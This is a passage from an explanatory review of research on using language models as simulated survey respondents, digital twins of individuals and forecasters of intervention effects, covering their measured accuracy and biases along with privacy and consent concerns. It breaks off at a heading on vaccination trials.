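Suppose people rate banks from 0 to 100, two groups' real averages are 10 points apart, and the standard deviation within each group is 25. Group membership then explains 25 / (25 + 625), or about 4%, of the variation. If a simulation puts the averages 8 points apart with a standard deviation of 5 within each group, that share rises to 16 / (16 + 25), or 39%. The gap has shrunk by a fifth, but group membership explains about ten times as large a share of the variation, so researchers could correctly report either compression or stereotyping from the same data.

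That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that the gaps themselves were also too large. When they used the simulated answers to choose which group a company or campaign should target, the answers led to the wrong choice in 50% to 72% of cases. On cross-cultural values, the models produced a split between groups where real people had none in up to 41% of cases.

How much models exaggerate also depends largely on what the persona includes and what the question is about. Exaggeration is most common when the persona includes a political label. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) found that simulated party supporters gave extreme answers when asked about presidential candidates. A Korean study listed in *synthetic respondents*, a table of published studies, found that models overemphasized ideological differences on contentious issues.

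| Study | Traits in the persona | Subject | Simulated group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, US part | Demographics, party and political views | Social attitudes | Too large |
| *Random Silicon Sampling* | Demographics and party | Presidential candidates | Too large |
| da Silva and colleagues | Demographics and country, no party | Happiness, political ideology | Too small in all 26 tests |
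| da Silva and colleagues | Demographics and country, no party | Religious attendance, social trust | Too large in 9 of 26 tests |
| Peng and colleagues | Profiles of real respondents | Ideal families | Too small |
| Ratto | Demographics | Access to services, lived experience | Erased on some questions |

Models have a great deal of training text about what Republicans supposedly think, including on subjects such as banks, where party hardly matters, but little that would help them predict how happy a married, employed 45-year-old is. This explanation fits most of the table, but Chen and colleagues also found exaggerated group differences in their international data, where the personas had no political label. They looked at one trait at a time, whereas da Silva and colleagues compared hundreds of narrow groups, among which the real differences are larger.

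The way researchers ask for answers also affects how much simulated groups differ. In Verasight's strongest test, which asked for probabilities, simulated partisans were too close to an even split even though their personas included party. Pew's digital twins, by contrast, differed too much. Da Silva and colleagues found that how much groups varied depended partly on whether they read a model's token probabilities or had it write out answers, and they advise against comparing results across the two methods. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A model fine-tuned on survey answers did much better, and *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) reports that it captured the differences between groups, especially those by political stance and education.

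If a simulation makes group differences too small and also puts them in the wrong places, multiplying them all by the same factor will not fix it. Da Silva and colleagues found too much variation between groups in nine tests, and the structure score exceeded 0.1 in only one of them.

### Opinions that hang together too tightly

A simulation can match the overall result and every group's result on each question, yet still get wrong how people's answers to two questions combine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the population wants higher taxes on the rich and half wants easier access to abortion.

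| Opinions | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| For both | 30% | 45% |
| For higher taxes only | 20% | 5% |
| For easier abortion only | 20% | 5% |
| For neither | 30% | 45% |

Support is 50% on each question in both columns. But 40% of the real people combine a left-wing view with a right-wing one, compared with 10% of the simulated people. The correlation between the two opinions is 0.2 in reality and 0.8 in the simulation. A campaign that used the simulation to estimate how many voters agree with it on only one of the issues would get a quarter of the true number.

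Political scientists call this tightness *constraint*. One measure of it is how much of the variation in people's answers can be captured by a single scale, such as left to right. The scale that captures the most is called the first principal component. For two questions with a correlation of r, it captures (1 + r) / 2 of the variation, which is 60% for the real people above and 90% for the simulated ones. Another measure is the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 when the opinions are unrelated and 0 when some of them follow completely from the others. For two questions it is 1 − r², which is 0.96 for the real people and 0.36 for the simulated ones.

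Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, applied both kinds of measure to 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. The simulated people's opinions were substantially more constrained than those of real people. They repeated the human calculation on many resampled versions of the survey, so an unusual sample of Americans is unlikely to explain the difference.

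The simulated opinions showed more constraint than real ones, meaning they were more tightly linked to each other, largely because they all followed from the same few demographic facts. Statistically removing the influence of the persona's traits reduced constraint far more in the simulations than among real people. Real people's opinions are also connected for reasons that a demographic profile doesn't contain, such as experience, upbringing or an argument that once convinced them. The models also overemphasized the main dimension of disagreement and missed secondary ones, such as those that separate a libertarian from a religious conservative who votes for the same party.

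Suchecki and Florès found the same weakness in simulated answers for Europeans, which varied along fewer dimensions than real answers and resembled the output of "a consistent rule applied to a few key cues". The problem remained even though the personas included personal values.

Someone might use a silicon sample to estimate how polarized a country is, or whether a compromise between two parties could win a majority. Both answers depend on how many people hold mixed views, and this kind of simulation leaves those people out. Comparing its toplines with those of a real survey would not reveal the omission.

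### Accuracy in other countries

Most tests use American respondents, and their results may not hold elsewhere. Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. The best models only tied with the baseline, the demographic lookup table, on the General Social Survey. Every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline on the World Values Survey.

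*SocioBench* (2025) found that models generally simulated African respondents less accurately than people from Europe, North America and Oceania. Even the best models in that test gave the right answer less than 40% of the time on average, though all of them are now old. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* found that models were less accurate for less educated people, and that this drop was much larger in Chile than in the United States. Models can therefore be especially unreliable for poor people in poor countries, who are also among the hardest to reach with ordinary surveys.

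In a more encouraging result, *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) found that even GPT-3.5's output often followed the demographic patterns in a British household survey about inflation. But Britain produces a great deal of English text about its economy, so the result may not hold elsewhere. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, concludes that accuracy varies by country and cultural dimension and must be checked separately in each new setting.

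Fine-tuning a model on answers from the country it simulates can bring the average answer closer to the real one but make the amount of variation less realistic. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models for Germany and Mexico, using answers to survey questions other than the four in the test. Mexican training moved the simulated average closer to the real Mexican one by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the combined score for accuracy, adaptability and structure within Mexico fell slightly, by 0.010. In both countries, the simulated groups matched the real amount of variation less well, with the median adaptability score dropping from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico. All the prompts and training texts were in English, so training in German or Spanish might have worked better.

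The averages did not reliably show whether the training had helped. German training raised Gemma-4-31B's combined score on happiness within Germany by 0.37, a very large improvement, but hardly changed how well the model matched the German average.

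## Can a model stand in for one particular person?

A digital twin is useful only if it can predict how the person it simulates would answer new questions, because the answers in its prompt are already known.

### Twins built from interviews

A team based mainly at Stanford University ran the first large test, the interview project that Anthis and colleagues describe. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society, and built a twin of each person from the transcript. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money.

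People don't always give the same answer twice. The researchers therefore had the participants repeat the questions two weeks later and judged each twin against the person's own consistency:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share of answers the person repeats

In the first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, this figure was 85% on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the twins gave the right answer 85% of the time. The division makes sense because nobody can predict an answer that the person would change on a whim, but it also makes weak simulations look strong. The current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much the division raises the scores. In the table below, the last column is the middle column divided by 79.5%.

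| Source of the predicted answers | Answers matched | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% without a language model or any knowledge of the individual, which makes a normalized accuracy of 85% much less impressive. Demographic traits close about a twentieth of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds. Detailed personal data therefore helps a great deal, but even the best of these twins gets more than one answer in four wrong.

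A score of 100% wouldn't mean perfection either. Suppose a woman says yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always says yes will match her 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy will be 118% (0.80 / 0.68).

The comparison most favorable to the twins is with a conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same question. That model matched 72.6% of answers, and the twins with both kinds of data did about as well without using anyone's answers to that question. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it, though they collected the data before the company existed.

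### The Columbia mega-study

The General Social Survey is decades old, so language models' training data probably includes a lot about its results. A team led from Columbia University set a harder test that included many previously unpublished questions. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. *Science Advances* published the final version in September 2026 as *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026). The final version uses the same data but adds an analysis of how the twins go wrong, and its conclusions are harsher.

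The twins came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions over four surveys. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included classic experiments on biases in judgment and a study of prices. In an initial test, the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% after normalization.

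For the mega-study, 1,784 of these people took part in one or more of 19 new studies, and their twins answered the same questions. GPT-4.1 played each twin, with that person's earlier answers in its prompt. The researchers preregistered the studies, publicly recording their plans before collecting the data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a news article or apply for a particular job.

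The mega-study scored accuracy by distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between twin and person / length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, they differ by 1 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 83%. The correlations in the table show how well the twins rank people by their answers to a question.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
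|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points better than random answers, which score 63%. Random answers do this well because a guess rarely lands at the opposite end of the scale from the real answer. Always choosing the middle does better still. If real answers were spread evenly along a slider from 0 to 100, a "twin" that always answered 50 would have an accuracy of 75%.

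On a seven-point scale, the twins' predictions were off by about 1.5 points on average, compared with about 1.6 for the model given no information about the person. Adding more than 500 of the person's answers reduced the error by less than a tenth of a point. The improvement over a model given 14 demographic traits was not statistically significant.

The personal data improved the correlation more, but 0.20 is still weak. It means that one set of answers accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other (0.20 squared). Peng, Brucks and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Using such twins to pick the customers most likely to buy a product would work only slightly better than chance. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines the separate question of whether such a weak signal can still reduce the number of real people a survey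 needs.

Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, whereas the mega-study calculated them across people for each question. A correlation across questions can be high even if the twin has no information about the individual. Almost everyone rates honesty above cruelty, so if a twin does the same, its answers will correlate well with almost anyone's.

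### Ranking people without matching them

Correlation can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. This happened with one of the 164 outcomes, for which participants rated how strongly they felt a lack of control. When the researchers replaced demographic personas with full profiles, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

The researchers explain this with two people of similar demographics, one of whom answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4.

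| | First person | Second person | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 2 | 4 | |
| Twin given demographics | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Twin given a full profile | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The demographic twins don't distinguish between the two people. The full twins rank them correctly and get the difference between them right, but each is still off by one point, so they are no more accurate than the demographic twins. The full twins would help a charity that wants to call its most likely donors first, because that requires only the ranking. They wouldn't improve its estimate of how much money will come in, which requires accurate levels.

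Errors in the levels also make the average over all the twins inaccurate. On a typical outcome, the twins' average was 0.352 standard deviations away from the human average. If answers have a standard deviation of σ, the average of a random sample of n real people has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The twins' squared error is about (0.352σ)², or 0.12σ², which is what a sample of about eight people would give. This slightly overstates the twins' accuracy, because squaring an average gap gives a smaller number than averaging the squared gaps.

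A company may therefore estimate the average answer about as well by asking ten strangers as by using hundreds of twins. That is the typical outcome, though the twins came much closer on some questions than on others. Adding more twins would help as little as adding personas did in Verasight's simulated polls.

### How the twins go wrong

The twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes (94%), even though a twin is supposed to avoid this under-dispersion by reflecting what makes its person unusual. The twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers than to the real person's. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were on average 0.252 away from the real person's answers, 0.175 away from the answers the model gave without personal information, and 0.132 away from those of a twin built from demographics alone.

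Peng, Brucks and colleagues read the last figure as evidence of stereotyping, which would also fit the exaggerated group differences Smith reported for Pew's twins. The comparison is a little unfair to the twins, since real people are much less consistent than the model. In the original Twin-2K-500 surveys, people's repeated answers differed from their first ones by about 0.18, so even a very good twin would not have matched its person exactly. But this inconsistency can't explain why the correlations were so low.

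Compared with their human counterparts, the twins also expressed more belief that people are fair and can be trusted, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more comfort with algorithms that make hiring decisions. People rated an idea as less creative if they were told that a twin had produced it, while the twins gave lower creativity ratings to ideas from humans.

On factual questions, the twins tended to answer correctly even when the person didn't. They also showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stick with a preselected option) in a famous published experiment but not in an unpublished one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiment.

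Correlations were higher for questions about social life, thinking and technology, and lower for political questions and those where one answer looks more respectable than the others. In Verasight's experience, politics is the easiest subject to simulate, but Verasight was estimating percentages for the whole population, mostly on questions that people answer along party lines. The mega-study tested predictions of which individuals would score higher, and it had only 12 political outcomes, including whether the government should regulate pricing practices.

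Changing the model didn't make the method work well. The researchers tried GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its random variation switched off. All these models are older than the Claude model in Park and colleagues' revision, so the exact scores may be out of date.

### Whose twins are more accurate?

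Twins in the mega-study were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance. The obvious explanation is that the training data contains more text by and about such people. Moderates may also be easier to match on any measure of distance, because a model whose answers are near the middle of the scale will rarely be far from theirs.

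Respondents' inconsistency may explain another part of the accuracy gaps between groups. If members of one group change their answers more often, even an unbiased twin will match them less often. In the revised Stanford study, twins built from interviews and surveys showed accuracy gaps of 2.7 percentage points between education groups and 2.6 between income groups. The gaps in how consistently those people repeated their own answers were larger, at 3.5 and 3.9 points. For twins built from demographic traits alone, however, the education gap in accuracy was 6.9 points, well above the 3.5-point gap in consistency, so in that case the model itself was biased.

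### When does more information help?

A detailed profile hardly improved accuracy in the Columbia mega-study, but it raised the share of matching answers by 12 points in the Stanford study. The Stanford twins also agreed with their own person more often (73% of the time) than with a generic simulation (64%), while the Columbia twins agreed more often with the generic simulation.

Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the profile bears on the questions. Although Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, the interviews still contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. The Columbia profiles consisted largely of personality and ability tests, which reveal little about whether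 someone would share a given article. These profiles seem to have lacked the necessary information, since even a standard machine-learning model that had them, plus up to 650 other people's answers to the same question, never reached an average correlation of 0.29.

A Dutch study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), found similar results using a long-running panel that surveys the same households year after year. For each of two tasks, the researchers built twins of 500 people from answers given before 2023, then compared the twins' answers with the same people's later ones. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when given no information about the person, 50.7% when given 34 background facts, and 52.1% when also given a summary of the person's earlier answers. It did best, at 53.1%, when the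 researchers also supplied the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new question.

Years of survey history thus added 2.4 points over background facts. The improvement was greater for the population as a whole, where the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers fell from 0.375 to 0.306 (0 is a perfect match). Twins did best on questions where most people agree and for respondents with common patterns of answers, so they were least useful for the unusual people whom a demographic persona also misses. They were better on family, religion and political values than on leisure, personality and social integration. Jia and colleagues also sorted the real people and the twins separately into types by their answers, and in most tests the two sets of types had almost nothing in common.

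The amount of text a model gets about a person matters surprisingly little. Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The mega-study's twins did about as well when given a summary a tenth as long as the full profile.

Predicting how someone would react to changed circumstances is harder than inferring their current views. Interviews record what people think much more often than what would change their minds. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a test in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. The best model inferred their current beliefs correctly 78% of the time but predicted their answers in new hypothetical situations only 69% of the time, compared with the participants' own consistency of 86%. One model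 became slightly worse at predicting answers in new situations as it received more of the interview. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right 89% of the time about the direction of a change of mind, but only 49% of the time about whether the person would change their mind at all.

### Privacy and consent

The data that makes a twin more accurate is also the hardest to anonymize, since a life story can identify the person who told it even without a name. Park and colleagues worked with their university's ethics board for more than six months on the terms of consent. They replaced names with pseudonyms, restricted the data to academic use, and have not released the interviews. Participants have 25 years to ask for their data to be removed, and they were warned that full anonymity was hard to achieve.

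Twin-2K-500, by contrast, is public, though it omits the identifiers that would let others contact the participants. Columbia Business School's Digital Twins Lab offers a website where users can ask 2,000 digital twins any question. A real respondent can skip a question about sex or religion, but a twin will guess an answer, which the person may never see. At the accuracy reported so far, many of these guesses will be wrong, but they can still harm the person if an employer or insurer believes them.

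Other twins copy people who have not explicitly agreed to it. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) used public posts to train models to reply as real users of the social network X. The paper acknowledges that such a model could produce convincing fake posts in a real person's name. Keeping some of one's life offline may also offer less protection than people expect, because a model given a fraction of a person's interview simulates them nearly as well as one given the whole interview.

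Private messages also belong to more than one person. *Who are you?* (2026), which tested chatbots that imitate particular people, points out that messages can include a relative's address or a friend's sexual history. The owner of the archive can consent to a chatbot built from it, but the friend has not. The researchers removed identifying details, let the model look up messages without training on them, and destroyed the data at the end. A commercial product released in August works from a local copy of the archive, where the platform cannot enforce rules about consent.

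*AI YOU Town* (2026), a prototype for personal twins, proposes that people should be able to inspect, correct and delete what a twin has inferred about them. It would also bar using a twin for high-stakes decisions about the person it represents. Inspecting, correcting and deleting are easier when the data is in a prompt or a searchable file than after a company has trained a model on it, because deleting the file doesn't remove what the model has learned.

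Consent also has to cover later models. Park and colleagues told their participants in 2024 that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time" and might infer more than they could at the time. Two years later, they ran the same interviews through Claude Opus 5.5, which did not exist when the participants agreed.

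## Can models predict how people will respond to an intervention?

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a text message will persuade more people to get vaccinated. It can use a language model to simulate people with and without the message and compare their answers, or it can give the model the trial plan and ask it to forecast the effect directly.

A simulated experiment gives the right answer only if the personas react to the message roughly as people do. A direct forecast can instead rely on what the model has learned from reports of earlier trials, including how often promising interventions had no effect. This knowledge will probably help less when an intervention is unlike any that researchers have tried.

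### Simulated survey experiments

The best evidence for simulation comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. In a survey experiment, people read different texts, such as two arguments for a policy, then answer the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same material, had it answer as a range of Americans, and compared its average answers across the texts.

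The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that preceded the article, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Its correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when its training data ended, so memorized results can't be the main explanation.

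However, the predicted effects were much too large. Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* article, says they were around twice the real size. This is a serious error for anyone planning a trial, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who expects an effect twice the real size will recruit a quarter of the people the trial needs.

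A correlation across many experiments can also hide mistakes within each one. Suppose three experiments each test two messages, with these invented effects in percentage points.

| | Experiment A | Experiment B | Experiment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effects of the two messages | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 | 9 and 10 |
| Predicted effects | 2 and 1 | 6 and 5 | 10 and 9 |

The correlation between predicted and actual effects is 0.95 across all six, yet the predicted effect is larger for the worse message every time. The predictions are therefore useful for identifying which topics people will change their views on, but not for choosing a message on a given topic.

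A megastudy, which tests many treatments at once on the same outcome, comes closer to that choice. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The treatments in a megastudy often have such similar effects that even a study with tens of thousands of participants can't establish which is best, so no forecaster could score very high. According to Bickley, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone, which suggests that people and models make partly different mistakes. He also notes that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

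Simulation seems to work less well when an effect depends on a second factor, which researchers call an *interaction*. For example, a message might persuade young people but annoy older ones. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a test in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The simulations recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and they distorted effect sizes. A model that predicts the average effect well may therefore still be a poor guide to choosing different messages for different people.

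### Simulated groups

People often make decisions together, and discussion might strengthen or weaken the effect of an intervention. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat three foreign-policy experiments in which real people had decided alone, in groups of equals or as a leader with advisers. In one experiment, participants saw the same response to an epidemic described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. In another, they judged whether a military incident was deliberate, and the number of deaths varied. In the third, they evaluated the same proposal attributed to different authors, to test whether people thought less of it when it came from an adversary.

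For people deciding alone, the simulation correctly classified all three effects as positive, negative or not clearly either. In the groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Coin flips would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the group result on its own is weak evidence.

The simulation could have succeeded even if it ignored the discussion. In the original human experiments, discussion did not significantly weaken the biases that people showed individually, so the individual effects were enough to predict the direction of the group effects. The epidemic question is also a variant of one of the most famous problems in psychology, which must have appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data. A harder test would use groups whose discussions reversed the individual result.

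### Why "no effect" is a hard forecast to beat

Most interventions change people only a little, so someone who always predicts an effect of zero will usually be close. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a policy by 2 percentage points. Forecasts of zero and 4 points would both miss by 2 points, even though the second gets the direction right.

The same holds for any effect. If the real effect is τ and a model predicts exactly twice that, its squared error is:

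(2τ − τ)² = τ² = (0 − τ)²

A model that ranked every intervention perfectly but doubled every effect would therefore do no better on this measure than always predicting zero. If it also ranked some interventions wrongly, it would usually do worse. GPT-4's simulated effects in the *Nature* study were about twice too large, so they could correlate highly with the real effects and still be less accurate on this measure than predicting zero. Halving the predictions would remove most of the problem, but a researcher needs results from real experiments to know how much to shrink them.

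Predicting zero effect for every intervention can't help a charity decide which three of ten possible letters to test, because it rates them all the same. But a ministry that wants to know whether a program is worth its cost needs the size of the effect, and for that purpose a forecast should at least be more accurate than predicting zero.

### Asking the model for the result

In an encouraging early test of direct forecasts, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to predict the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts. But this was a single study, so it shows little about how accurate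 forecasts would be on other subjects.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals. Field experiments test interventions in everyday settings instead of in a laboratory or survey. For each conclusion, the model was given a description of the experiment and chose from three options: the true finding, its reverse, and a statement that usually claimed no relationship. For example, it might choose whether housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it or are unrelated to it.

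The model chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its real advantage may be smaller, because if most published conclusions report some effect, a guesser who always ruled out "no relationship" would be right about half the time. The experiments also appeared in journals between 2000 and 2024, so many results were probably in the training data, although Chen, Hu and Lu checked the 2024 papers separately for signs of memorization.

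The model tended to repeat its errors. When the researchers asked each question several times, it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so it can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. It did worst on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The researchers removed numbers from the conclusions before the test, so these figures only measure whether the model predicted the direction of an effect.

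The size of an intervention's effect was long harder to predict than its direction. *Automated Social Science* describes a system that simulates social interactions, such as an auction, and estimates causal effects from them. When the researchers asked the model directly what its own simulations would find, it predicted the signs of the effects well but their sizes unreliably. Prices in the simulated auction were also much closer to the predictions of auction theory than the model's direct guesses were. These results favor simulation over direct forecasting, but the study compared predictions with theory and other simulations, not with the behavior of human bidders.

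### Forecasts of new economics trials

Much newer models can forecast the size of an effect. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) started with plans that researchers had registered publicly before their studies, almost all of which were randomized trials. Vivalt had AI models turn the plans into precise numerical questions, such as how a shop's pricing would change the share of visitors who bought something. In separate requests, Vivalt then asked models without internet access for an average forecast and a range of likely results.

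The screened sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers first released in 2026. Each model answered questions only from papers released after its reported training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with a cutoff at the end of April, that left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome where about half of people choose yes, one SD is 50 percentage points, so the error is about 2.7 points. That is small compared with the effect of a program that raises the figure by 15 points, but nearly as large as the effect of one that raises it by 3.

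The average error was higher, at 0.098 SD, because a few papers with surprising results account for much of the total error. The table compares Astra with always predicting zero by mean squared error, which gives these papers even more weight.

| How the errors are averaged | GPT-6 Astra | Always zero | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper counts equally | 0.021 | 0.040 | 47% |
| Every question counts equally | 0.016 | 0.026 | 36% |
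| Every paper counts equally, without the trials' own chance error | 0.015 | 0.038 | 62% |

The last row adjusts for chance differences between a trial's reported effect and the true effect. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the reported one because of these differences. Vivalt subtracted the squared standard error from each squared forecast error for the 538 questions that had the necessary figures. By that calculation, the forecasts had almost two-thirds less error than a forecast of zero.

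Astra also beat a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers, which had a mean squared error of 0.035. So its success does not come merely from knowing that interventions usually help a little. Its forecasts also were not exaggerated in the way GPT-4's simulated effects were. On a line of best fit, the reported effect rose by 0.86 SD for each 1 SD increase in the forecast.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, contained it 65% of the time. Wider ranges generally came with larger errors, which is perhaps the most useful finding for someone deciding which trials to run. A wide range marks an intervention that the model can't predict well and that may need a trial.

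The 862 questions come from only 21 papers, which is a small sample because effects within one trial tend to be correlated. Astra's mean squared error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper was left out, so no single paper changes the result much. The selection of questions is a bigger concern. Vivalt's models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans, but most were dropped because the papers did not report a matching result or reported one that could not be converted to a common scale. Studies with detailed plans may also be the easiest to forecast, since forecasts tended to be more accurate for longer plans.

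Some results might have leaked into the training data despite the cutoffs. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and had the models flag any result they recalled. They flagged none from the papers in the study, though they flagged some from papers that earlier checks had excluded. The forecasts still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the model had predicted best. Leaked results should have been concentrated among the removed papers, so leakage is unlikely to explain the forecasts' overall success.

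### Realistic answers and accurate effects

When researchers simulate a new intervention, they have no real effect to compare with the simulated one, so they usually check whether the simulated answers look like those of real people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether that check works. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either received one of 11 interventions about climate change or served as a comparison group. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a measure of environmental action.

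Li and Ji gave three language models the profiles of the real participants and compared the simulated answers with predictions from two ordinary statistical models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the language models missed individuals' scores by 24 to 26 points, and the statistical models missed them by 23 to 24. But the language models missed the treatment effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the statistical models' 4.3 to 4.4, a difference that the errors on individual answers would not have revealed.

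Models did not reliably predict effects more accurately in countries where their simulated answers were more realistic. The rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was only 0.10. For the GPT model, only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. Two further experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship.

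Li and Ji compared how realistic the models' answers were under different prompts, using only the comparison group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included example answers from similar respondents, but that prompt made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, the Claude model's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions. It made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of the nine combinations and cut the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. But it didn't consistently make the answers more realistic, so a researcher choosing by realism would not have selected it.

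Treatment effects are usually small compared with the differences between people. A prompt that captures who is worried about the climate and who isn't can greatly improve a model's match with individual answers, yet still distort its estimate of an intervention's effect, which may be only a few points.

The models in this test were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and old by late 2026. Their errors are weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra would simulate the same experiment. With any model, though, realistic answers in the comparison group contain no information about how people react to a message that group has not seen.

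### The gap between attitudes and behavior

The three models were worst at predicting what people would do. Psychologists have long known that people's stated beliefs and intentions are often a poor guide to their behavior, and call this the attitude–behavior gap. Someone may sincerely support vaccination but never find the time to book an appointment. Acting takes effort, money or a change of habit, unlike ticking a box on a survey.

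In the climate experiment, simulated people's actions matched their beliefs much more closely than real people's did. The correlation between beliefs and actions was 0.11 for real people and 0.39 in the GPT model's simulations, rising to 0.49 with the example answers and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Interventions that changed real people's beliefs more did not change their actions more (a correlation of −0.03), but in the simulations with the values prompt, the correlation between the two effects was 0.82.

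Li and Ji then rewrote three of the interventions to see what was driving the model's predictions. Reversing the argument in a message about the scientific consensus lowered the predicted effect on belief by 4.5 points, as one would expect. The predictions for action made little sense. Removing the persuasive content raised the predicted effect by 3.5 points, while reversing the argument lowered it by 1.3.

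Telling the model that behavior usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes did not reliably improve its predictions of action. The error fell by 2.1 points for one intervention, hardly changed for another and rose by 8.1 points for the third. Even with this general rule, the model apparently could not predict well which interventions get people to act. This is an important limit on the evidence from survey experiments, most of which measure what people say after reading a text.

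### Two vaccination trials

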